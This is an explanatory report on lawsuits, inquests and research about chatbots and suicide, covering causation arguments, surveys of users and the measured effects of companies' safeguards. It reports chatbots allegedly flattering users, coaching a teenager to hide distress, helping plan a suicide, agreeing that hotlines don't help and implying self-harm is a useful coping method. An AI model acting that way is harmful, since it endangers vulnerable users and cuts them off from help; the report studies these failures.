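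Google says in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. It adds that its models generally do well in such conversations but are not perfect. Gavalas believed that Gemini was his wife, so he may not have taken the clarification or the referrals seriously.

Presenting death as a passage could increase capability for suicide, but the interpersonal theory fits the rest of the case poorly. Someone who expects to join a loving partner may not feel alone or like a burden, and may not believe he is ending his life.

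### Suits filed in October and November 2026

Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers allege that over three months ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis.

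The lawyers stress that Habib had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. However, the lack of another known cause doesn't show that ChatGPT was responsible. Igor Galynker, a psychiatrist whose work Techdirt discusses, has lost three patients to suicide in almost 40 years, and none had told him they intended to harm themselves.

In early November, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, called Emma in the suit, sued Google over AI Mode, a Gemini-powered feature of its search engine. BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT on its laptops but not Google search. Emma survived. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers, a former school counsellor still received alerts from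 the school's monitoring software and warned her parents in time for them to step in.

By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini. Her lawyers allege that it diagnosed her with several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from family and friends. Hiding her distress would have cut her off from help. The alleged diagnoses fit the three-step theory better than the interpersonal theory, because a girl with a close family could lose hope over an illness she believed she had.

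Google told the news agency AFP that it was reviewing the claims and taking them very seriously. It says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them. One of Emma's lawyers replied that the safeguards were "obviously insufficient", since she could keep going back.

### The legal position in December 2026

No court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a user's suicide. In the most important ruling so far, federal judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of Garcia's suit. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the surviving claims included wrongful death and a breach of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. Conway dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

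Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that a defect in a product caused harm, but does not have to show that the company was careless. Claims about design could be hard to separate from claims about ideas, because a chatbot's design determines much of what it writes.

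At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what happened to Setzer. It also doesn't bind the California courts hearing most of the other cases. Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits, including those over the suicides of two teenagers. Techdirt argues that a settlement is weak evidence of who was right, because companies settle such suits to keep their names out of headlines about suicide.

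Most of the suits against OpenAI are now part of one California proceeding. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined 12 cases, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases until a judge took over. Not all of them concern suicides, and only five of the eight cases in the original motion include wrongful death claims, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

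By late July the proceeding had grown to about two dozen suits. Lawyers told the judge the number could reach 50 or more and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). No trial date appears to be public. A wrongful death case against OpenAI is also proceeding in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to pause or dismiss it in favour of the state proceeding.

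The suits against Google are at an early stage. Emma's parents are also suing under California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in 2026. Their case may therefore test whether the law covers a chatbot inside a search engine. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has moved from state to federal court.

Whether a chatbot is a product remains unsettled. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), developers argue that the usual analysis of design defects doesn't suit a chatbot's output. Hyler raises another open question: whether Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also covers text written by an AI.

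State governments have also begun to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of harming children, partly by offering guidance on self-harm. Frances and Pierre (2026), two psychiatrists, describe a suit by Kentucky that accuses Character.AI's maker of unfair and deceptive practices. That claim is about the company's conduct, so the state may not need to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death.

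### Coroners' findings in Britain

British coroners investigate how a person died but don't decide who is liable. In March 2026, the coroner Christopher Wilkinson held an inquest into the death of Luca Cella Walker, who had asked ChatGPT for specific information about suicide. Wilkinson said that ChatGPT seemed to apply "an element of worry" about the questions, but that this "certainly doesn't stop the conversation", according to part of a Guardian report republished by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026). He was concerned about the effect of AI software but felt unable to act because its scope was growing so fast. These remarks criticise ChatGPT's replies but aren't a finding that it caused the death.

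*Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025), a London coroner's report to Google about a child's suicide, concluded that a website the boy had visited probably reinforced his decision and so contributed to his death. English inquests decide such questions on the balance of probabilities (whether something is more likely than not), so a coroner could reach a similar conclusion about a chatbot without ruling out other causes.

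### What a transcript can show

Suppose Daniel writes at midnight that he is going to wake his sister and tell her everything. The chatbot replies that she needs her sleep and he can talk to it instead, and he writes back that he'll leave her alone. The transcript would show what he said he would do, what the chatbot advised and how he responded. If he had already decided against telling her when the chatbot replied, its advice would matter much less.

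The transcript couldn't show whether he would have woken her, or whether talking to her would have helped. It also leaves out anything that happened outside the chat, which might include an argument that afternoon or an unanswered call from a friend. And people don't always write what they mean.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old, are suing OpenAI. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how, at about four in the morning, he indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. ChatGPT replied with a farewell that told him he "did good". That reply is very strong evidence that the safeguards failed, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT led him to the decision, because he had already announced it. The earlier messages would be needed to judge how he reached it, and even they couldn't show whether a better reply would have changed his mind.

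A complaint quotes the messages that best support the plaintiff's case and can omit dozens of others between two quotations, so OpenAI's appeal to a "full reading" of Raine's chat history is reasonable. The full history could show that Raine was at risk before he used ChatGPT, but neither it nor the excerpts can show whether he would have died without it. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT did not cause his death therefore goes beyond what the transcript can establish, as would a confident statement that it did.

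### The argument over causation

The plaintiffs argue that the harm was foreseeable because it followed from ChatGPT's design. In their memorandum to the Superior Court of California, they list sycophancy, humanlike expressions of empathy, a memory that stores intimate details, a push to continue conversations, and constant availability that can replace human relationships. They also argue that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing or warnings. On this view, it doesn't matter that a user was already vulnerable, because a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect many of them to be.

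Tests have repeatedly found that chatbots give sycophantic or dangerous replies, so a developer can foresee them. The evidence that such replies make people suicidal is much weaker. A jury might therefore find that a company designed its chatbot carelessly but doubt that the design caused a particular death.

Techdirt, by contrast, argues that people should distrust anyone who confidently blames a chatbot for a suicide, because experts who have spent decades studying suicide often can't tell which of their own patients will die. It says that using a chatbot before a suicide doesn't make the chatbot the cause, any more than keeping a diary would make the diary the cause. Techdirt accepts that some replies could make a crisis worse, but sees no evidence that different replies would have made a person's despair vanish.

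This is a good argument against certainty, but prediction and causation are less alike than it implies. Doctors can't predict which smokers will get lung cancer, yet they know that smoking causes it. They learned this by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and individual case histories could not have replaced that comparison. A contributing cause also doesn't have to be the whole explanation. California juries typically decide whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which allows for other causes, but conduct generally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

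Even good population data might not show whether a chatbot caused a particular death. Suppose that among 10,000 people in similar danger, 100 would die by suicide within a year if none of them used a chatbot, and 150 would die if they all did. If the chatbot prevented none of the original 100 deaths, it caused 50 of the 150. The probability that it caused any one of the 150, chosen at random, is one in three. A civil court normally requires evidence that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death, so every family could lose even though the chatbot had caused 50 deaths.

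The same totals could also result from a larger effect. If the chatbot prevented 30 of the original 100 deaths and caused 80 others, there would still be 150 deaths, but it would have caused more than half of them. Evidence about the individual, including the transcript, can raise or lower the probability that the chatbot caused a particular death. A transcript in which someone abandons a plan to get help immediately after the chatbot advises against it is much stronger evidence that it did than one in which the chatbot merely fails to object.

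### Which cases become public

Frances and Pierre count at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character.AI's maker by the end of 2025, involving six adults and four minors. Seven of these ten people died by suicide. The suits can't be used to estimate the proportion of minors among the people harmed, because several of the law firms involved specialise in harm to young people, and EdTech Law Center invites parents on its website to submit a form if a school computer has hurt their child.

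A case also depends on someone finding the conversations. Police could examine Leo Barber's online activity only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Emma's lawyers allege that Google gives ordinary account holders complete records of their AI conversations but withholds them for student accounts. If nobody can open the account after a death, the death may never be linked to a chatbot, even if one played a part.

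People whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. If a suicidal man took a chatbot's advice to wake his sister one night and was still alive a year later, the conversation would probably stay private. The published cases therefore can't show how often chatbots do harm, how often they help, or how many of the people who died would have been expected to die by suicide anyway.

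## Outcomes among people who use chatbots

The deaths that reach court are a small and unrepresentative selection, so estimating how often chatbots harm or help people requires studying ordinary users. Researchers have asked users about their experiences, searched psychiatric records, and compared the mental health of heavy users with that of other people. These methods can find signs of harm or benefit, but they can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Studies that follow people over time are better suited to that question, and randomised trials are better still, but both have produced much less evidence.

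### Teenagers who report harmful messages

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who direct the Cyberbullying Research Center, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Chatbots had exposed 14.7% of them to self-harm messages and 13.0% to suicidal messages, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) describe the same figures more strongly, as the shares of teenagers whom a chatbot had encouraged to harm themselves or to have suicidal thoughts.

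This difference matters because a chatbot that asks a teenager about suicidal thoughts has sent a message about suicide without encouraging it. The abstract also mentions "promotion of self-harm or violence", which supports the stronger description. However, none of these summaries quotes the question the teenagers answered.

It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of chatbot users or of all the teenagers. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 47.1% had experienced at least one of 13 risks, but describes this figure once each way. Only 60.2% had ever used a chatbot, so the 13.0% for suicidal messages represents about 8% of all the teenagers if it is a share of users, or about 22% of users if it is a share of all the teenagers.

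Boys, white teenagers, heterosexual teenagers and 13-year-olds reported most types of harm more often than others. The researchers found the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive because earlier studies had found more online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. Some respondents may have given joke answers, a known problem in anonymous surveys of teenagers that can greatly inflate the figures for rare experiences. But boys were also more likely to use chatbots for friendship and emotional support, so they may have had more conversations in which these harms could occur.

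Even if only a tenth of the reports were accurate, that tenth would represent well over 100,000 American teenagers. The published results don't show whether the messages affected anyone's suicidal thoughts.

### People who say a chatbot helped them

The best-known evidence of benefit also comes from users' own reports. In 2024, Maples and colleagues published a survey of students who used Replika, which at the time ran on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. About 3% said that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts or kept them from acting on those thoughts. Zuromski and colleagues describe this as preventing a suicide attempt. The survey included students who had never been suicidal, so the share among those who had been must be higher than 3%.

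These students know that they felt suicidal, talked to Replika and survived, but they can't know what they would have done without it. Most people with suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide. A family that blames a chatbot for a death also can't know what would have happened without it, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of account and dismiss the other. A survey of users also can't include anyone who died.

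In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health, mostly Inflection's Pi. Most reported a positive effect, and some called it life-changing. A 60-year-old American said that talking to a chatbot had made him less inhibited with other people and helped him start therapy with a human, whereas clinicians fear that chatbot users will withdraw. Another participant had tried a chatbot more than 50 times and found it no help when emotions were most intense, which is when a suicidal person might need it most.

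Some users reported benefiting from advice that judges in the tests of companion apps might well have flagged as encouraging isolation. Pi advised a 17-year-old to cut off a group of mean friends completely, and the teenager felt freer afterwards. ChatGPT advised a 40-year-old woman to contact her family only in extreme situations, and she said this had totally changed her life. She mentioned violence when explaining why she had felt unable to break with them. Under the interpersonal theory, the effect on belonging would depend on whether these relationships had involved any mutual care, which a transcript may not show.

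Most of the young people whom McBain and colleagues surveyed rated the advice they got as helpful, though AJMC (2026) notes that such ratings may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm what users tell them. Zuromski and colleagues worry that a teenager who feels understood may believe they are getting enough help and put off telling a parent or seeing a professional while their symptoms get worse.

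The evidence is mixed on whether people replace professional help with chatbots. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 511 American adults who had used both AI and a human professional for their mental health. Of these, 28.4% thought they had seen professionals less often since starting to use AI. Some may have replaced therapy with a chatbot, but others may have finished treatment or felt better. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) describes research on adolescents in England which suggests that AI supplements conventional help rather than replacing it.

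### Danish psychiatric records

Medical records can show harm that patients don't recognise. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and colleagues searched the records of a regional psychiatric service for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The search covered nearly 54,000 patients, according to Fortune (2026). PsyPost reports that the search included common misspellings and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements. They concluded that using a chatbot had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients.

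The most common consequence was worsening delusions, in 11 of the 38 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* lists suicidal ideation and eating disorders as the other main problems, so suicidal ideation affected at most 11 patients.

The 38 patients were about 0.07% of those whose records the researchers searched and 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Staff could record chatbot use only if they knew about it, so 0.07% is probably too low. Staff were also more likely to mention a chatbot that seemed to be causing trouble, so 30% is probably too high for patients who use chatbots.

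Østergaard called the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg", according to Healthcare in Europe. The number of such notes rose over time, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. He thinks the evidence already justifies urging caution for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

That advice seems sensible, since these patients lose little by being cautious and their delusions can be dangerous. But the notes can't show that chatbots caused the harm. A patient who is becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot more because of the delusions, and the study did not compare these patients with similar ones who never used a chatbot.

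### Suicidal thoughts, depression and heavy use

Surveys allow researchers to compare users with non-users, a comparison the Danish study lacked. The survey by Ueda and colleagues is the most relevant because they asked directly about suicidal thoughts. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49. They classified the 18.2% who had thought about killing themselves at least "sometimes" in the past year as having suicidal ideation.

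Heavy users made up 5.5% of respondents. They discussed their mental health with AI every day, or for at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four days a week. People with suicidal ideation had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users compared with people without it (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95), after adjustment for age, income, symptoms of depression and anxiety, whether people had a friend to confide in, and other factors.

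If that ratio applied to the whole sample, about 10% of people with suicidal thoughts would be heavy users, compared with about 4.5% of everyone else. About two-thirds of heavy users would not have suicidal thoughts. The confidence interval is wide because there were only 99 heavy users. The question about suicidal thoughts covered a year, so some people may have had them before they started using AI for support.

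Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) measured depression in a much larger survey, published as *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. In spring 2025, they asked 20,847 people how often they used AI for any purpose. People who used it once a day scored about 1.1 points higher on a 27-point depression questionnaire than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored about 0.9 points higher. Daily users also had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression.

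The heaviest users had slightly lower depression scores than once-a-day users, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If AI use steadily worsened depression, the heaviest users would be expected to have the highest scores. The association was strongest among people aged 45 to 64 and not significant among those aged 18 to 24, although the younger group was much smaller. Only personal use was linked to more depressive symptoms, not use for work or school. One of the questionnaire's nine questions is about thoughts of self-harm or being better off dead, but these results use the total score, so they are evidence about depression and not specifically about suicidal ideation.

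*Beyond Frequency* (2026), a study of Chinese university students, shows how such associations can mislead. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more depressive symptoms (a standardised coefficient of 0.039), but the coefficients were larger for writing assistance (0.060) and programming (0.057). Help with programming seems unlikely to make students depressed. Perhaps students who are struggling with their work are both more depressed and more likely to ask for help with it.

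### How seeking help could produce these associations

Suppose that 180 out of 1,000 people have suicidal thoughts, and that a chatbot has no effect on anyone's mental health. People with suicidal thoughts often sleep badly and find it hard to confide in others. If 10% of the 180 therefore use the chatbot heavily, compared with 4.5% of the other 820, there will be 18 heavy users with suicidal thoughts and 37 without.

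Heavy chatbot use and suicidal thoughts could be linked through reverse causation, in which suicidal thoughts lead people to use chatbots heavily. Even if chatbots had no effect on these thoughts, a survey could find them in 33% of heavy users and 17% of everyone else. The odds ratio would be 2.35, close to the one Ueda and colleagues found.

The same explanation could apply to the other surveys. A depressed person may have more personal worries to discuss with AI, and Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit this explanation as well as they fit AI causing depression. Teenagers who already think about suicide probably raise the subject with chatbots more often, so they see more messages about it. As with loneliness, a third factor, such as losing a job, could explain both the depression and the AI use.

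Statistical adjustment only partly solves the problem. Ueda and colleagues measured depression and anxiety with four questions, which can't capture everything that leads a suicidal person to seek help. Adjustment can also hide harm. If heavy chatbot use made people depressed and the depression made them suicidal, adjusting for depression would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

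Other evidence supports the idea that people who are already unwell seek out chatbots. McBain and colleagues found a link between talking to a physician about mental health and asking a chatbot for advice. Sandle reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used chatbots for mental health support, and that the rate was much higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people.

It is less clear that people turn to chatbots for suicidal thoughts in particular. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would go for help with such thoughts. They were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or professionals. People with more severe anxiety were more inclined to use a chatbot.

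After accounting for people's general willingness to seek help, Heo and colleagues found that those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to contact friends but more inclined to turn to an intimate partner. The result for friends fits the worry that chatbots displace human support, but the result for partners goes against it. Either result could be due to chance, because the study had few participants and made many comparisons. Intentions are also an imperfect guide to what someone would do when alone late at night.

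### Following people over time

Studies that follow people over time, like Folk and Dunn's study of loneliness, could test for reverse causation. In August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues reported that no study had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their suicide risk, efforts to get help or use of treatment. The following month, a review by Nagata and colleagues found that most research on adolescents had questioned them only once.

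Nagata and colleagues describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents. Depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The adolescents' wish for escape or social connection partly explained why distress led to dependence. This supports reverse causation, although the study dates from 2024 and covered more than generative AI. It measured dependence on AI, not what the AI said, so it can't rule out harm from particular conversations.

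Zuromski and colleagues propose following teenagers at high risk, such as those who have been in a psychiatric hospital. The teenagers would answer short surveys several times a day about their mood, any suicidal thoughts and whom they had contacted for support, including chatbots. They could also share their chatbot transcripts or use a chatbot that researchers had set up to save conversations automatically. Researchers have already run similar surveys with high-risk teenagers, but without the questions about chatbots.

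A diary study compares each person with themselves on different days. Suppose Daniel has stronger suicidal thoughts on mornings after long conversations with a chatbot than on other mornings, even when he felt equally bad the evening before. That would make the chatbot a more plausible cause. But an argument with his sister at ten at night could explain both the long conversation and the bad morning.

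The transcripts would help test this. If his mornings were worse only after the chatbot had agreed that he was a burden, and not after equally long conversations in which it had questioned that belief, an argument would be a less convincing explanation. The researchers could also check whether he tended to describe himself more harshly before the chatbot agreed. If he did, his own state of mind might explain both the chatbot's agreement and the worse mornings.

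### Trials of therapy chatbots

Randomised trials avoid reverse causation. Perlis and colleagues cite a trial that suggested benefits from a chatbot trained specifically to discuss mental health symptoms. Siddals and colleagues cite studies in which two older therapy apps, Woebot and Wysa, improved symptoms of depression. These apps followed fixed scripts instead of generating their own replies. Meta-analyses of scripted chatbots found small benefits that did not last. Another meta-analysis found that generative chatbots reduced distress more than scripted ones.

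These findings concern depression and distress. Depression and suicidal thoughts often ease together, but a chatbot could improve the average participant's mood and still fail to help the few who are in danger. Trial staff may also step in when a participant is at risk, but nobody does this for most people who use ChatGPT alone. A chatbot designed by clinicians for therapy may behave very differently from a companion app, so benefits from one aren't good evidence about the other.

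A trial must also be large to detect a change in suicidal thoughts. Suppose that 18% of participants would have such thoughts without a chatbot, as in the survey by Ueda and colleagues, and that using one reduces this to 15%. A trial would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 5% or lower. A small trial that finds no effect on suicidal thoughts is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe or that it doesn't help.

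### Why a small effect on deaths would be hard to detect

Deaths by suicide are so rare that studying them requires far more participants. The worldwide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if using ChatGPT made no difference.

In September 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar estimate in an interview. He reasoned that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide and about a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT, so about 1,500 of those people would have been users. That comes to 78,000 a year. The two estimates are close because both assume that users die by suicide at the average rate. Neither is based on a count of users' deaths, and both include users who never mentioned suicide to ChatGPT.

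Assuming a baseline of 72,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT users, a 1% increase caused by ChatGPT would mean 720 more deaths a year, and a 1% reduction would mean 720 fewer. Case reports could not show which of these was happening. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a 2026 review that found 36 cases in media reports, including cases of psychosis and emotional dependency as well as suicide. Yet if even one in ten of the 72,000 had written to ChatGPT about suicide, 7,200 people a year would have discussed suicide with it and then died by suicide, even if it had no effect on any of them.

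National death statistics wouldn't reveal a 1% change either, because nobody knows the expected number of deaths that precisely. If the underlying rate among users were 10 per 100,000 instead of 9, the expected number would rise from 72,000 to 80,000. *The Parallel Consultation* gives a figure of 700 million weekly users for 2025, which at a rate of 9 per 100,000 would lower the expected number to 63,000. Both changes are more than ten times the size of a 1% effect. A very large effect would be easier to notice. If ChatGPT doubled the suicide rate among its users, suicides worldwide would rise by about 10%.

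Even an ideal randomised trial could not reliably detect a 1% increase, because it would need about 1.75 billion people in each group for a year. The groups combined would have more than four times as many people as use ChatGPT.

But any effect is unlikely to be the same for all users. Suppose that 8 million of them have ten times the average risk, so that about 7,200 would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot. If ChatGPT affected only these people, the same 720 extra deaths would be a 10% increase. A trial limited to them would need about 1.8 million people in each arm, which is still impractical but about a thousand times smaller than a trial drawn from all users.

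Suicidal thoughts and attempts are much more common than deaths, so a study of people at high risk could be far smaller if it measured thoughts or attempts instead of deaths. But most people who have suicidal thoughts or survive an attempt do not go on to die by suicide, so a change in either would be only indirect evidence of a change in deaths.

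## Safeguards and their measured effects

A company can quickly measure how a safeguard changes its chatbot's replies, but it needs a large study to learn whether users have fewer suicidal thoughts. Nearly all published results are therefore about replies. No study found so far shows that any safeguard has changed suicidal thoughts or behaviour among chatbot users.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to interrupt | What has been measured |
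|---|---|---|
| Retraining with clinicians' help | Agreement with harmful beliefs, missed risk, dangerous information | Replies |
| Routing risky conversations to another model | Poor replies from a less safe model | No separate result found |
| Alerts to a parent or trusted contact | Withdrawal and secrecy | No result found |
| Break reminders | Long sessions that displace sleep and company | No separate result found |
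| Age limits on companion apps | Minors' attachment to a chatbot | No result found |
| Warnings that a chatbot is not a professional | Use of a chatbot in place of professional help | Intentions in an imagined scenario |

### Retraining ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI reported on a retrained version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal replies, rating models' replies or advising on what a good reply should contain.

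The report gives three main results for suicide and self-harm. In live use, replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines became an estimated 65% less common. Clinicians who rated 630 replies in difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model met the guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5.

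In the automated test, failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, which is close to the estimate for live use. But OpenAI gives no starting rate for live use, and it can count only the conversations its software detects. In OpenAI's separate test category for self-harm intent, the score rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, so failures fell by nearly half.

OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and graded its replies against them. Clinicians provided a partial check, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The improvement is probably real, but its size depends on OpenAI's definition of a good reply.

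The retraining also targeted emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, such as attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships. The automated score for this rose from 50% to 97%. This matters for loneliness because OpenAI taught the model to encourage contact with other people. But in the MIRROR-Eval comparison a year later, the newer GPT-5.5 sometimes presented itself as a substitute for human company, so a high score on a company's own test may not carry over to someone else's test.

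### Results for 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation. It improved significantly on conversations in which no single message reveals an intention to self-harm. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so it is unlikely to have improved just by refusing more.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from the same month, reports that the model avoided harmful replies to single messages about suicide and self-harm 99.3% of the time through developer access and every time with the instructions used in Claude's app. Longer conversations were much harder. In these tests, another Claude model played the user, and a conversation passed only if Claude behaved appropriately throughout.

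| Model | Appropriate conversations, no added instructions | Appropriate conversations, with the app's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 100% |

The margins of error are as large as 14 points, so the differences between models may be due to chance, but the difference between the two columns is too large for that. Fable 5.1's failure rate fell from 40% to 6% with the app's instructions, which helps explain why results can differ so much between apps and developer access. A company that builds a product on the model has to supply comparable instructions itself.

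Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 asked about suicidal thoughts more often than an earlier model. But it sometimes implied that self-harm was a useful way of coping, or reinforced a user's fears about seeking help and bad experiences with crisis services. Anthropic added instructions to the app against describing self-harm as effective, but they only partly solved these problems. Alice Carrier's mother alleges a more serious case of a chatbot reinforcing a user's doubts about crisis services, in which ChatGPT agreed that hotlines didn't help.

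Google does not appear to have published a similar self-harm score for its 2026 models. Each company writes its own test, so the companies' scores can't be ranked against one another.

### Routing, reminders, alerts and age limits

OpenAI introduced routing and break reminders at about the same time as the retrained model. Its 65% estimate covers the model and the additional safeguards together, so it doesn't measure either feature's separate effect.

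The best evidence for routing risky conversations to a better model is indirect. In Anthropic's test of conversations that older models had handled badly, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately far more often than Opus 4.1 when it took over partway through. Switching to a better model can therefore help even late in a conversation, if the system notices the risk.

The case for break reminders rests on the association between heavy chatbot use and loneliness, but heavy use may not cause the loneliness. If someone writes to a chatbot until four in the morning because they can't sleep, a reminder may only tell them what they already know.

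Alerts address secrecy more directly. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents when a teenager may be in acute distress. According to Emma's lawyers, alerts from her school's monitoring software led to a warning that reached her parents in time. This is a single case and involved a different kind of system, but it shows how an alert could help.

An alert could also backfire. Suppose Daniel has named his sister as his trusted contact. She might learn what he has been hiding and tell him that she wants him around. But if he confided in the chatbot to avoid worrying her, the alert could make him feel like more of a burden or lead him to stop mentioning suicide.

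Age limits prevent harm only if they keep minors out and those minors don't turn to something worse. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, and Claude's app is for adults only. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that minors can often misstate their age.

OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to users it knows or predicts are under 18. It trained GPT-6 Astra to avoid romantic role-play with them and to encourage them to contact parents, teachers or other trusted people. The model improved on the self-harm test for this age group, but it improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and activities.

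### Warnings that a chatbot is not a professional

A randomised experiment has tested warnings, though not with real chatbot conversations. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and similar problems. They randomly assigned each student one of four descriptions of the chatbot, with a privacy assurance, a warning about its professional limits, both or neither.

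| Description | Intention to seek professional help (1–5) | Risk of overreliance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 3.34 | 3.10 |
| Privacy assurance only | 3.39 | 3.03 |
| Warning only | 3.77 | 2.66 |
| Both messages | 3.96 | 2.42 |

Averaged across the privacy conditions, the warning raised intentions to seek help by 0.5 points and lowered overreliance by about the same amount. Students rated their own overreliance by reporting how likely they were to do things such as delay seeking help because the chatbot seemed useful.

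Students read the warning, which advised contacting professionals or emergency services when distress was severe, and then answered a questionnaire about whether they would do so. Some may have repeated the advice they had just read. The researchers say that the results concern intentions and not actual help-seeking, and none of the students had to act on the warning during a crisis.

Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who works on suicide prevention and has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside wants chatbots to say "I'm a machine" whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts, and to direct the user to people. She welcomes parental controls and age prediction but considers them "not nearly enough".

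A reminder that a chatbot isn't a person might help someone who has begun to treat it as one. But many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person they could burden. They would learn nothing new from the reminder and might take it as a rejection.

### Where clinicians and companies differ

In their primer for the Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz compare companies' practice in early 2026 with clinical practice. A major difference is what follows a referral. Clinicians aim for a "warm handoff", in which they connect the person directly with the next source of help. They may also work with the person to write a safety plan that lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Giving someone a hotline number does neither, and Saltz and Leibowicz question whether ending a conversation that way counts as adequate support.

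Safeguards also differ between companies. Google's published policy was to redirect high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, whereas OpenAI favoured empathy and calming exercises alongside a referral. Anthropic used a classifier to trigger a crisis banner. Meta supplied an optional safety model for outside developers.

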